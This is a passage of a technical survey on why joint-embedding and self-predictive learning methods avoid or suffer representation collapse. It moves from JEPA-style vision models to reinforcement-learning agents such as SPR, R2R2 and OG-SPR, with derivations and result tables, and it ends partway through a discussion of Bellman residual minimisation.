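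$$L = \|P(E_\theta(x), \Delta_y) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\|_1 ,$$

where $x$ is the visible part, $y$ the hidden part and $\Delta_y$ its position.

To explain why training avoids the constant solution, Bardes and colleagues adapt BYOL's argument about an optimal predictor to absolute error. With this loss, the best prediction is the median of the target given the context. They hypothesise that the EMA target keeps the predictor close to this optimum. The argument treats the target as fixed, so it does not rule out the encoder and target slowly collapsing together.

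The original V-JEPA schedule raised $\tau$ from 0.999 to 1 over 90,000 steps. For longer training, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) fixed $\tau$ at 0.99925, and *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) kept that value. With this setting, the share of old weights in the target encoder halves about every 920 steps. V-JEPA 2.1 trains for 147,000 steps, so its target changes slowly at each step but follows the encoder closely over a whole run. *MJEPA* (2026), which learns from video and sound together, also uses stop-gradient and an EMA target.

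These safeguards do not remove every shortcut. Mur-Labadia and colleagues extended the loss to the visible patches because V-JEPA 2 had encoded little local detail. The change improved a linear classifier that labels each region of a picture from 22.2 to 33.8 on a standard overlap score, but reduced action-recognition accuracy from 72.8% to 62.5%. They suggest that the model can satisfy the new term by copying the context features. Applying the loss at several depths of the encoder restored action-recognition accuracy to 72.1%.

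### Training near the collapsed point

De Melo Costa and colleagues study how such a system behaves when the encoder and its copy both output almost zero. The system collapses if a small disturbance dies out, but a feature can emerge if the disturbance grows.

They use a linear encoder, target encoder and predictor, and create the context by setting some input features to zero at random. They also assume that the system splits into independent parts, called *modes*, each combining one direction in the data with one direction in the predictor. Let $w$ be the size of a mode in the encoder and $a$ its size in the EMA copy. Then

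$$\dot w = \gamma a - \sigma w, \qquad \dot a = \beta\,(w - a).$$

The *drive* $\gamma$ (not a discount here) measures how strongly the target increases the encoder's output. The *decay* $\sigma$ measures how strongly the squared error penalises large predictions, and $\beta$ is the speed at which the copy follows the encoder. When the copy matches the encoder ($a = w$), the mode changes at the rate $(\gamma - \sigma)w$, so it grows if the drive exceeds the decay.

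A lagging copy does not change this condition. Solutions that grow or shrink as $e^{\lambda t}$ must satisfy

$$\lambda^2 + (\beta+\sigma)\lambda + \beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0, \qquad \mu = \gamma/\sigma .$$

The last term is the product of the two roots. If $\mu > 1$, the product is negative, so one root is positive and the mode grows. If $\mu < 1$, the product is positive and the sum of the roots is negative, so both solutions die out. SimSiam's one-number model fits this pattern, with drive $p$ and decay $p^2(1 + \sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, so $\mu > 1$ exactly when $p$ is smaller than the best linear predictor.

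The calculation treats the predictor as fixed, although training changes it. De Melo Costa and colleagues prove that this approximation is accurate near the collapsed point. The predictor's gradient there is proportional to the square of the encoder's size, so the predictor hardly changes until a feature has grown.

### What moves the ratio

Multiplying the predictor by $\alpha$ multiplies the drive by $\alpha$ and the decay by $\alpha^2$, so $\mu$ is multiplied by $1/\alpha$. A predictor that starts with large weights can therefore cause collapse.

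Masking affects directions differently. Suppose the data have two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The direction in which they vary together has variance $s = 1.8$, and the direction in which they differ has $s = 0.2$. If the context keeps each feature with probability $k$, the drive is proportional to $ks$. The decay is proportional to $k(1-k) + k^2s$, because two features appear together only with probability $k^2$. The data's contribution to the ratio is then

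$$\frac{s}{1-k+ks}.$$

If the predictor contributes a factor of 2, then with $k = 0.8$ the ratios are about 2.2 for the shared direction and 1.1 for the difference, so both grow. With $k = 0.2$, they are about 3.1 and 0.5, so only the shared direction grows. Heavy masking thus strengthens the dominant direction but loses the other, which is dimensional collapse. The rank of the growing part of the encoder is at most the number of directions with $\mu > 1$, which we can call the "rank budget".

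In this model, the EMA rate sets how fast a feature grows or collapses, but not which of the two happens. When the copy moves much more slowly than the encoder, the relevant root is approximately $\lambda = \beta(\mu - 1)$. With V-JEPA 2.1's rate, a feature would double in about 920 steps if $\mu = 2$, and in about 9,200 if $\mu = 1.1$. V-JEPA is nonlinear and uses a different optimiser, so these numbers only illustrate the scale. With $\mu = 0.5$, a slow copy delays collapse but does not prevent it.

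### The test on tables

De Melo Costa and colleagues trained 810 small models on three datasets of tabular records, varying the predictor's starting scale and the share of features in the context. They measured how well a linear classifier performed on the representations and normalised the scores within each dataset. Effective rank at the end of training is in brackets.

| Predictor's starting scale | Little context | Medium context | Much context |
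|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0.509 (4.6) | 0.737 (14.5) | 0.872 (16.3) |
| medium | 0.433 (3.9) | 0.603 (5.9) | 0.789 (14.3) |
| large | 0.465 (4.1) | 0.507 (4.6) | 0.586 (5.9) |

The best group had a final loss of 0.098, and the worst had 0.015. The rank budget estimated from the ratios correlated with effective rank at about 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third, where the strongest data directions had nearly equal variance and were hard to tell apart.

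The median ratio is a less reliable guide than the budget. With a small predictor, the median started at 2.46 with little context and 1.76 with much context, although much context gave far better representations. In the two-feature example, heavier masking can raise some ratios while leaving fewer directions able to grow. The threshold was also less clear in T-JEPA, a nonlinear transformer for tables. In one group, three quarters of the modes had starting ratios below about 0.55, but effective rank still rose from 7.7 to 17.1.

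### A predictor that starts as the identity

The theory suggests starting with a predictor that changes its input very little, so that arbitrary large weights cannot dominate early training. De Melo Costa and colleagues built such a predictor, ResidualPred, for transformers. In a transformer, each patch normally mixes in information from the others through attention. ResidualPred adds a large bias that makes each patch attend almost only to itself at first, though training can later change this.

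ResidualPred raised linear-evaluation accuracy in every reported comparison. Accuracy rose from 8.6% to 21.3% on the tabular dataset Helena. In small I-JEPA models, it rose from 64.6% to 68.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.1% to 42.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In a short run on full ImageNet, accuracy was 25.2% with the standard predictor, 29.2% with the spread regulariser SIGReg, 31.7% with ResidualPred, and 32.2% with ResidualPred and SIGReg combined.

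The ImageNet runs lasted 30 epochs, and extending them to 90 reduced ResidualPred's advantage. Nobody has tested ResidualPred with I-JEPA's full training recipe, where a better start may matter less. Freezing the predictor at its starting weights collapsed the representation and removed the whole gain, so starting the predictor as the identity only helps if it can then learn.

### An early phase of useless representations

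*Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, describes a temporary failure early in training, in which the prediction loss falls rapidly while the representations remain useless for later tasks. This "collapse phase" lasted thousands of steps with both images and sensor time series.

The proposed cause is that the EMA target stays too close to the encoder, which makes prediction trivial and lets the system reduce its loss without extracting any structure from the data. To escape this phase, the encoder's updates must outpace the EMA's smoothing. Masking also affects the risk. The work includes a diagnostic for detecting the phase during training.

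*Diagnosing and Fixing Encoder Collapse in Tiny JEPA Code Transition Models*, a small preprint on models of code, reports that networks with about a million parameters stopped improving after some 700 steps because the target encoder had followed the encoder too quickly and collapsed. Keeping the target encoder nearly frozen fixed the problem.

These results seem to conflict with the linear theory, in which the EMA rate cannot turn collapse into growth, but that theory covers only a small region around zero and takes the predictor's state as given. A network with random initial weights already produces different outputs for different inputs. A nearly fixed target preserves those differences for longer, so the encoder can learn from them, as in BYOL's experiment with a frozen random target. By the time the target catches up, the encoder and predictor may have reached a state where features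 can grow. A slow target could therefore change whether a full network collapses, even though near zero it changes only how fast features shrink or grow. Once $\mu$ exceeds 1, it also slows the growth of useful features.

### Does a variational loss rule out collapse?

Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, claims a stronger guarantee. Despite the similar name, VJEPA is not Meta's video model; the V stands for "variational". The predictor outputs a probability distribution $p$ over the target representation $Z_T$ instead of a single vector, and the target encoder also outputs a distribution, $q$. The loss is

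$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(Z_T \mid Z_C, \xi)\big] + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z_T \mid x_T)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $x_T$ is the hidden input, $Z_C$ the context's representation and $\xi$ the position of the target. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. Here it compares each target distribution with a fixed bell curve centred on zero.

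Huang's theorem states that no global optimum has a constant context encoder, provided that at least two hidden inputs have different target distributions and that the predictor can give different outputs for different contexts. If the context encoder is constant, the predictor must use the same distribution for all targets at a given position. Its lowest possible loss is then the entropy of the mixture of those targets' distributions, which exceeds their average entropy by the mutual information between the hidden input and its representation. Huang concludes that a predictor with an informative context can achieve a lower loss.

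This conclusion holds only if the context carries information about the target, a condition the theorem does not state. The predictor receives the context, not the hidden input, so if the context and target are statistically independent, a constant context encoder does as well as any other. Images and videos easily meet this condition because their visible and hidden parts are related.

The assumption that the targets are diverse is more serious, because they come from a copy of the encoder being trained. The KL term does not make the targets diverse, because it compares each input's distribution with the same bell curve and is smallest when every input has exactly that distribution. A penalty on the distribution of the whole batch could instead require the representations to spread out.

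Suppose training could also choose the target encoder freely. The prediction term can never be smaller than the average entropy of $q$, and it reaches that bound when $p = q$. For a one-dimensional bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the entropy plus the KL term is, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac12\big[\kappa m^2 + \kappa v - (\kappa-1)\log v\big].$$

If $\kappa > 1$, this has a single minimum at $m = 0$ and $v = 1 - 1/\kappa$, the same for every input. The joint loss reaches this minimum when the target encoder and the predictor both return that distribution for every input, so all its global minima are collapsed. If $\kappa < 1$, the loss has no minimum, because narrowing all the distributions lowers it without limit, whether or not their means differ.

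In Huang's training algorithm, however, gradient descent updates only the context encoder and predictor, and the target encoder follows as an EMA of the context encoder. The KL term depends only on the target encoder's weights, so it contributes no gradient to the context encoder or predictor. The theorem therefore applies to a target that is already diverse, and whether it stays diverse depends on the EMA dynamics. If the context encoder collapses and remains constant, the target encoder eventually becomes constant too, and the diversity assumption fails.

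A frozen target encoder with varied outputs would satisfy the assumption permanently. *Rethinking JEPA*, also presented at ICLR in 2026, trains a target encoder to reconstruct hidden pixels in videos, freezes it, and then trains a second network to predict its representations of the hidden regions. The first stage is grounded in pixels, and the second network cannot change its targets. These networks outperformed V-JEPA 2 encoders in tests with frozen representations, and they did well even when the target encoder was small and imperfect.

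## Agents that predict their own next representation

A reinforcement learning agent sees a sequence of states, so the next state can replace BYOL's second view. The agent encodes its current state, takes an action and predicts the next state's representation. Its encoder usually also feeds a value estimate, so it receives gradients based on reward, which BYOL and SimSiam lack. However, a constant encoder still minimises the prediction loss.

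### SPR: learning Atari games from two hours of play

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues introduced SPR in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) for agents that have little experience to learn from. They tested it on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play. The usual allowance is 50 million steps, or 39 days of play.

The underlying agent is Rainbow, an improved DQN. It learns a *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, by temporal-difference learning. SPR adds a latent prediction loss. The encoder turns the screen into a representation $z_t$, and a transition model $h$ predicts the following ones from the actions taken, feeding each guess back in:

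$$\hat z_{t+1} = h(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+2} = h(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \quad \dots$$

SPR's model predicts representations for each of the next five steps. A copy of the encoder computes the targets, and a projector and a small prediction head process the predictions as in BYOL. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between prediction and target, summed over the five steps. SPR adds twice this loss to Rainbow's loss, and both losses train the encoder.

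The full version of SPR also shifts each screen image by up to four pixels and varies its intensity. The table gives scores with these alterations, averaged over ten random seeds. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches an expert human.

| Variant | Median over games | Mean over games |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow alone | 0.346 | 0.480 |
| SPR | 0.415 | 0.704 |
| SPR, predicting one step ahead | 0.301 | 0.570 |
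| SPR, no prediction over time | 0.271 | 0.507 |
| SPR, online target | 0.278 | 0.515 |
| SPR, no projector or prediction head | 0.171 | 0.437 |
| SPR, unnormalised squared loss | 0.040 | 0.047 |

With an online target, the median score fell below Rainbow's while the mean stayed slightly above it. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the drop to collapse, although they measured game scores and not the representations. They warn that a handful of games determine the median. The online target seems to have removed most of SPR's benefit without ruining the agent, which could still learn from Rainbow's own loss.

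The copy that supplied the targets did not need averaging. The team tried nine values of the EMA rate $\tau$, from 0 to 0.999, on ten of the games. At $\tau = 0$, the targets come from the current encoder, behind a stop-gradient. This setting scored best with altered images, although BYOL had failed with it. Without alterations, the rate mattered less, and the team chose 0.99.

They offer two reasons for the difference. First, the Q-learning loss also trains the encoder, and it discourages collapse because an encoder that gives every state the same representation cannot support different values for them. Second, altering the images may make the stabilising effect of averaging redundant, leaving only the drawback that a slow target holds back early learning. An agent with 100,000 steps then spends many of them following a poor policy.

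The unnormalised squared loss lowered scores far more than the online target did, leaving them barely above random play. SPR uses the first layer of the Q-learning head as its projector, so if the squared loss shrinks the projections, it also shrinks the input to the value estimates. That may be why this variant did so much worse than Rainbow alone.

Preventing the constant solution was not enough to make an auxiliary loss useful. The team also tried contrastive losses and a loss that spreads representations evenly over a sphere, all of which penalise a constant encoder. Agents trained with these losses had median scores from 0.172 to 0.231, below Rainbow's 0.346.

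### Why the best predictor protects the encoder

The SPR results come from agents trained on reward and prediction together. Tang and colleagues studied latent prediction without reward, in environments with finitely many states and an agent that follows a fixed policy.

The encoder is a table $\Phi$ with one row for each state and $k$ columns. Let $x$ be a vector with a 1 in the current state's position and 0 elsewhere. The state's representation is then its row, $z = \Phi^\top x$, and $z'$ is the next state's. A matrix $W$ predicts $z'$ as $Wz$, with error $e = Wz - z'$, and the loss is the average of $\|e\|^2$. The theorem assumes that $W$ is always the best predictor for the current $\Phi$, that the update of $\Phi$ treats $z'$ as fixed, and that training moves in infinitely small steps. The two gradients are

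$$\nabla_W L = 2\,\mathbb{E}[e z^\top], \qquad \nabla_\Phi L = 2\,\mathbb{E}[x e^\top]\,W .$$

The first is zero because $W$ is the best predictor. In other words, the errors are uncorrelated with the representation; otherwise a different $W$ could predict part of them. Multiplying the second gradient by $\Phi^\top$ produces the same correlation:

$$\Phi^\top \nabla_\Phi L = 2\,\mathbb{E}[z e^\top]\,W = 0 .$$

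Gradient descent moves $\Phi$ in the direction $-\nabla_\Phi L$, so $\Phi^\top \dot\Phi = 0$ and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big) = \dot\Phi^\top\Phi + \Phi^\top\dot\Phi = 0 .$$

Tang and colleagues call $\Phi^\top\Phi$ the covariance matrix, although it is computed without subtracting averages. Each column of $\Phi$ is a *feature*, a list of the values one representation dimension takes in every state. The matrix determines the features' lengths and the angles between them. Training keeps the matrix constant, so training can rotate the features together but cannot shrink one or reduce the angle between two.

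Complete collapse would make every column of $\Phi$ a multiple of the all-ones vector. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays constant during training, which rules this out if there are at least two features and they start out linearly independent, but not if there is only one feature.

The derivation does not depend on where the target comes from. The result is the same for an EMA copy, the current encoder behind a stop-gradient, or a frozen random network, provided $W$ is the best predictor for that target. The argument also covers the absolute error and a slightly modified cosine loss.

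### The two gradients in the two-state example

In the two-state environment, the code is $a$ in state A and $-a$ in state B, and the states swap with probability 0.9. To separate the two places where the code enters the loss, write $b$ for the code in the target, with $b = a$ in value. For a predictor that multiplies by $w$,

$$L = 0.9\,(wa + b)^2 + 0.1\,(wa - b)^2 ,$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2w\,(wa + 0.8b), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2\,(0.8wa + b).$$

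At the best predictor, $w = -0.8$, the gradient through the prediction is zero, so the whole gradient, $0.72a$, comes through the target. With an online target and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $a$ by 0.928, so less than a tenth of it is left after 31 steps. With stop-gradient, $a$ does not change.

An imperfect predictor breaks this balance. At $w = -0.9$ the first derivative is $0.18a$, so the code shrinks even with stop-gradient; at $w = -0.7$ it is $-0.14a$, and the code grows. If the errors in $w$ average zero and have variance $v$, the average gradient is $2va$, so the code shrinks on average. This may be why SPR collapsed with the squared loss, since its transition model is never exactly optimal.

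Tang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on 100 randomly generated environments, using 20 states and two features that started perpendicular. They tracked the absolute cosine between the features, which should stay near 0. It did when they used both the best predictor and the stop-gradient. When they let gradients flow into the target or added random noise to the best predictor, the features began to align, and more noise produced more alignment.

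Larger learning rates also caused alignment, and the reason follows from the derivation. A finite step changes $\Phi$ to $\Phi - \eta G$, where $G$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. Because $\Phi^\top G = 0$,

$$(\Phi - \eta G)^\top(\Phi - \eta G) = \Phi^\top\Phi + \eta^2 G^\top G .$$

The extra term is never negative in any direction, so no feature shrinks. But some directions grow faster than others and come to dominate the features, which makes the features more alike. Effective rank can therefore fall while the rank stays the same.

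### Which features training favours

The theorem determines only how much spread the representation keeps. To find which information it holds, Tang and colleagues also assume that every state is equally common in the data, that the features start perpendicular with length 1, and that the transition matrix $M$ is symmetric, so that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back.

An *eigenvector* of $M$ is a feature whose average next value is $\lambda$ times its current value, where $\lambda$, the eigenvalue, is the same in every state. In the two-state environment, the eigenvectors are the code $(1,-1)$, with $\lambda = -0.8$, and the constant code $(1,1)$, with $\lambda = 1$. Under the assumptions, the best predictor is $W = \Phi^\top M \Phi$, and the sum of its squared entries never falls during training. That sum is largest when the features span the same space as the $k$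 eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Training therefore tends towards features whose next values can be predicted well from the current state.

No eigenvalue of a transition matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the constant feature has eigenvalue 1, so it always ranks at the top. It takes up one dimension when there are several features, but it can be all the agent learns when there is only one. This happens if the two states start with a different code, A at 1 and B at 0. The next code then averages 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, and the best predictor multiplies by 0.1. The prediction from A is right on average, so A's code does not move at first. The prediction from B is 0, which is too low, so B's code rises. Training ends with both codes at about 0.71. The sum of their squares has stayed at 1 throughout, as the theorem requires, but the agent can no longer tell the states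 apart.

If B starts at −0.2 instead, the best predictor is negative, and training ends at equal and opposite codes. Between these outcomes, at codes of about 0.998 and −0.056, the best predictor is exactly zero. The encoder's gradient contains $W$ as a factor, so it is also zero there and training stops. The predictor returns zero for both states, and the representation has captured nothing about how the environment changes.

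Tang and colleagues identify four such points for this environment (their appendix swaps two coefficients, which gives the small code the wrong sign). They also write that training that starts near the code $(1,-1)$ ends at one of these points. This contradicts their theorem that the sum of squares cannot fall, since it is 0.64 at that code and 0 at the stopping points. The stopping points are unstable, so a small nudge sends training to one of the other two outcomes. Training does move slowly near them, because the updates are proportional to the predictor.

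The outcome also depends on the environment. If A and B each led back to themselves nine times in ten, the eigenvalues would be 1 and 0.8, and a single feature would converge to the same value for both unless its two starting values were exactly opposite. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally, without assuming symmetry, that if the eigenvalues are real and positive, training is unstable at any set of eigenvectors other than the top $k$.

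Without symmetry, the sum of squares can fall. In 100 simulated environments it still usually rose well above its starting value, but Tang and colleagues constructed a three-state environment where it hardly changed. States 1 and 2 both lead to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 3 leads to state 1. Grouping states by where they lead puts 1 and 2 together, but grouping them by which states lead to them puts 2 and 3 together, so a single encoder has to be a compromise between the two groupings.

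Their remedy is a second encoder that predicts backwards in time, so that each encoder can learn one grouping. In the three-state environment, this version improved steadily. On DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, it performed about as well overall as forward prediction alone. It scored up to 0.4 higher on the human-normalised scale in some tasks and lower in others.

### Actions, partial views and lost rank

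Ni and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that choose actions and may see only part of their surroundings. Their linear encoder, with weight matrix $\phi$, reads a window of recent observations and actions, and their linear predictor receives the action as well as the representation. If the predictor is always optimal and no gradient flows through the target, $\phi^\top\phi$ stays at its initial value, so an encoder that starts with full rank keeps it. They tested this on two small problems, one of them partially observed, with two-dimensional representations and 100 random seeds. The cosine between the two features stayed several orders of magnitude smaller with a stop-gradient or EMA target than with an online one.

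They also show how latent prediction and value learning can ground each other. Suppose an agent's $Q$ is correct and its next representation is predictable from the current representation $z$ and the action $a$. The expected reward then follows from the Bellman equation:

$$r(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big] .$$

An agent that learns both therefore needs no separate reward predictor. Ni and colleagues used this to design a simple algorithm that adds a single squared prediction loss to an ordinary value-learning agent.

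They tested it first in MuJoCo, a robot simulator whose tasks give a reward at almost every step. The representation had 50 dimensions and started at full rank. They encoded batches of 512 states and tracked the rank of the resulting matrix. With an online target, the rank fell far below 50 and the agents earned lower rewards on all four tasks. The rank fell further for robots with more sensor readings, which range from 17 numbers for the simplest robot to 376 for a humanoid. The rank fell less with both kinds of stop-gradient target. Online targets also reduced the rank when the loss compared probability distributions, though less severely.

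Value learning trained the same encoder in these runs, but even with frequent rewards it did not prevent dimensional collapse when the target was free to move. Frequent rewards had not been enough for SPR's online variant either.

The second test used 20 MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent explores a small grid world, sees only a 7-by-7 patch of it and receives a reward only on success. The base agent was R2D2, a value learner with a recurrent network as memory, and the highest possible rank was 128. Ni and colleagues ran nine seeds per task and averaged the rank over the tasks:

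| Training | Rank during training |
|---|---|
| R2D2 with latent prediction, EMA target | kept |
| R2D2 with latent prediction, detached copy ($\tau = 0$) | fell |
| R2D2 with latent prediction, online target | fell, below both of the others |
| R2D2 alone | fell |

The theory applies equally to an EMA target and a detached copy, because the derivation does not depend on where the target comes from, so it gave no reason to expect a difference between the first two rows. The difference must come from something the theory leaves out, such as nonlinear networks, large learning steps or an imperfect predictor. The imperfect predictor is a likely cause, since a slowly moving target gives the predictor more time to catch up, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

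In SPR's Atari experiments, by contrast, the detached copy scored best. If Schwarzer and colleagues are right that the Q-learning gradient protected SPR from collapse, the two results are consistent, because most steps in MiniGrid bring no reward and that gradient carries little information there. The experiments also differ in their losses, image alterations and networks, so comparing them does not cleanly test this explanation. The rank that R2D2 lost on its own comes from value learning with rare rewards.

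Preserving the rank of the representation did not produce the best agent. Latent prediction clearly outperformed R2D2, but predicting the next observation did better still. The observations in these tasks are small, clean and fully determined by the agent's actions, so predicting them wastes little effort. In MuJoCo tasks with 16 to 256 added dimensions of random noise, latent prediction did better, and agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend observation prediction for sparse rewards and latent prediction for noisy inputs. They note that they did not test agents that learn from pixels, and that their theory does not cover joint training with a value loss.

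### One predictor for each action

Tang and colleagues' theory averages over the agent's actions, while SPR and most practical agents give the action to the predictor. Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this changes. They use a separate matrix $W_a$ for every action $a$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W_a z - \mathrm{sg}(z')\big\|^2 .$$

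The earlier argument applies to each action's errors in turn, so $\Phi^\top\Phi$ stays constant here too. What changes is the choice of features. The analysis needs further assumptions: the data contain all actions equally often, each action has a symmetric transition matrix, and all these matrices share the same eigenvectors. Let $\lambda_a$ be an eigenvector's eigenvalue under action $a$. Prediction without actions ranks eigenvectors by the square of the average $\lambda_a$, and prediction with actions ranks them by the average of the squares. The two are related by

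$$\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}_a[\lambda_a]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_a(\lambda_a) .$$

Suppose the agent in the two-state environment can choose between "stay" and "swap", and each action always works. The feature $(1,-1)$, the only one that tells the two states apart, has eigenvalue 1 under "stay" and −1 under "swap". The average of these eigenvalues is 0, so a predictor that does not know the action gives both next states equal probability and ranks the feature last. A predictor that knows the action scores the feature by the average of the squared eigenvalues, which is 1, the highest possible score.

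Khetarpal and colleagues also subtracted the loss without actions from the loss with them, which leaves only the variance term. They compared all three losses on 100 random environments with ten states and four actions, fitting values to representations of four numbers. Predicting with and without actions gave similar errors for state values (6.48 and 6.32). The variance loss gave the best fit to the *advantage*, which measures how much better one action is than the average, but its error for state values was 10,005.53.

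The lack of a constant feature probably explains that enormous error. A constant feature's eigenvalue is 1 under every action, so its variance across actions is zero and the variance loss never selects it. Such a feature cannot distinguish states, but a linear value estimate without an offset needs one to represent the overall level of the values.

In tests with neural networks, the predictor with actions did better than the one without on three of four MiniGrid tasks and matched it on the fourth. It also did better on two of three classic control problems, such as balancing a pole, and tied on the third. The variance loss performed poorly on all four MiniGrid tasks. Each experiment used ten seeds. The results support the general recommendation to include actions, although the environments do not meet the theory's assumptions.

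### Alone or beside value learning

Theoretical work had favoured predicting observations, but experiments with full agents had often favoured predicting representations. Voelcker and colleagues trace this conflict to how agents use the prediction loss. It can be the only loss that trains the encoder, with the value function then learned from the resulting features, or it can be an auxiliary loss, with the encoder trained on both the prediction and value losses.

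In their linear analysis, a loss that predicts the next observation learns the top singular vectors of the transition matrix, while latent prediction learns eigenvectors. If $M$ is symmetric, the two sets of vectors span the same space. Otherwise the spaces can differ, and the singular vectors are the best small set of features for an unknown reward. Observation prediction should therefore give better features when used alone.

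This advantage depends on how the environment presents its states. Applying an invertible linear map to the observations can change the features that observation prediction learns in ways that have no clear relation to the original transitions. Latent prediction and temporal-difference learning still learn the same features, expressed in different coordinates. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that latent prediction works better as an auxiliary task, while observation prediction works better as a stand-alone loss. When they tested this with nonlinear networks in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the results partly matched the theory, but some games deviated from it.

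The results of Ni and colleagues fit this only partly, since predicting observations was also the better auxiliary task in MiniGrid. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), in which an agent learns only from its current policy's data, reports that the latent loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The paper suggests that the loss helps the value network retain information when the reward is uninformative. This explanation matches the MiniGrid result but remains a conjecture.

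### Reusing experience: R2R2

Robots collect data slowly, so their agents often make many gradient updates for each step in the environment. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, argue that this overfits the encoder and latent predictor as well as the value estimate. Their method adds two penalties to latent prediction. One is VICReg's variance term, which penalises any dimension whose standard deviation over a batch falls below a threshold. The other discourages dimensions from repeating each other:

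$$L_{RR} = \frac{1}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{b=1}^{N} z_{b,i}\, z_{b,j},$$

for $N$ inputs with $d$-dimensional representations $z_b$. VICReg's version subtracts each dimension's average before multiplying, and R2R2 does not.

With 20 updates per step, R2R2 raised the normalised score of TD7, an agent that already uses latent prediction, by about 22%. On a group of harder tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, it raised TD7's score from 1.02 to 1.32. Song and colleagues also added latent prediction to SimbaV2, a strong agent that doesn't normally use it. This improved SimbaV2, and adding R2R2 improved it further.

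R2R2 does not subtract the average, for a reason based on spectral theory. The constant feature is the top eigenvector, so subtracting averages would erase what the paper calls global information about the environment's dynamics. This reasoning is less convincing than R2R2's scores. VICReg subtracts the average only while computing its penalty, so the representation passed to the rest of the agent still contains it. R2R2's own penalty is larger when two dimensions both have nonzero averages, and its variance term penalises a dimension that is constant over the batch. The constant feature may matter as an offset for value estimates, as the variance loss of Khetarpal and colleagues suggests, but neither penalty clearly preserves it. R2R2's gains better support a different explanation, that spreading the representation helps when an agent reuses its data heavily.

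### Predicting the picture as well

*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent, OG-SPR, to predict its own representations five steps ahead, with targets from a target network. The agent also reconstructs the next camera image, which grounds the representation because a constant one would fail at this task. Latent prediction requires the representation to stay predictable over several steps, which predicting a single image does not. A third loss trains the agent to predict the sum of rewards over the next few steps.

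Adding the losses together did not improve performance much. Liu and colleagues suspect that applying the latent loss directly to the shared representation constrains it too tightly. They therefore placed two small linear layers, called adapters, between the shared representation and the latent loss. The encoder still receives the gradient, but the adapters do part of the fitting.

OG-SPR had the best average score in a comparison with strong agents of both kinds on 28 image-based control tasks, with 500,000 steps per task and five seeds. Its largest gains were on the dog and humanoid tasks. The weight of the latent loss was tuned on two of the tasks and kept fixed for the others. This loss is an unnormalised squared error, the kind that made a variant of SPR fail. OG-SPR differs from that variant in its target network, image reconstruction and adapters, among other things, so the comparison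 cannot show which of these prevented the collapse.

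## Value learning when rewards are rare

In the MiniGrid experiments of Ni and colleagues, R2D2's representations lost rank even when the agent was trained only on the value-learning loss. The reward is a grounding signal, but a reward that is almost always zero gives the features very little to represent.

A value network usually ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn a state $s$ into a feature vector $\phi(s)$, the representation, and the last layer multiplies it by weights $w$ to give $V(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$. For a step with error $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, temporal-difference learning moves the features in proportion to $\delta w$ and the weights in proportion to $\delta\,\phi(s)$. The features learn from that step only through $\delta$, so the pressure to tell two states apart comes from a difference between their targets.

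In Murphy's five-cell corridor, the values fall with distance from the goal, so the network must distinguish the cells to predict them. If the agent never enters the goal cell, every sampled reward is zero and $V = 0$ fits the data perfectly. The network can output zero by setting $w$ to zero, by setting all features to zero, or by giving every cell the same features, orthogonal to $w$. The loss is zero in each case, so minimising it does not require different cells to have different features.

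### Minimising the squared Bellman residual

One way to train a value estimate is gradient descent on the squared residual, with gradients flowing through both $V(s)$ and $V(s')$. Baird analysed such methods in *Residual Algorithms* (1995). According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), these methods are true gradient methods, so they converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with nonlinear networks and data from a different policy.

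The difficulty is the same as for latent prediction: the Bellman equation averages over next states, and the agent usually sees only one of them. For a reward that depends only on the current state, the squared error of a sampled step is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2 \mid s] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s]\big)^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s') \mid s\big) .$$

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives the same formula for action values. The variance term depends on the value function being trained, so a learner can lower its loss by making the next values more alike, even when this makes them wrong.

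Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to a winning state or a losing state. Leaving the winning state gives a reward of 1, leaving the losing state gives 0, and either ends the episode. Without discounting, the correct values of the starting, winning and losing states are 0.5, 1 and 0.

| Values | Start | Winning | Losing | Error on the first step | Error on the second step | Total |
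|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| lowest loss | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

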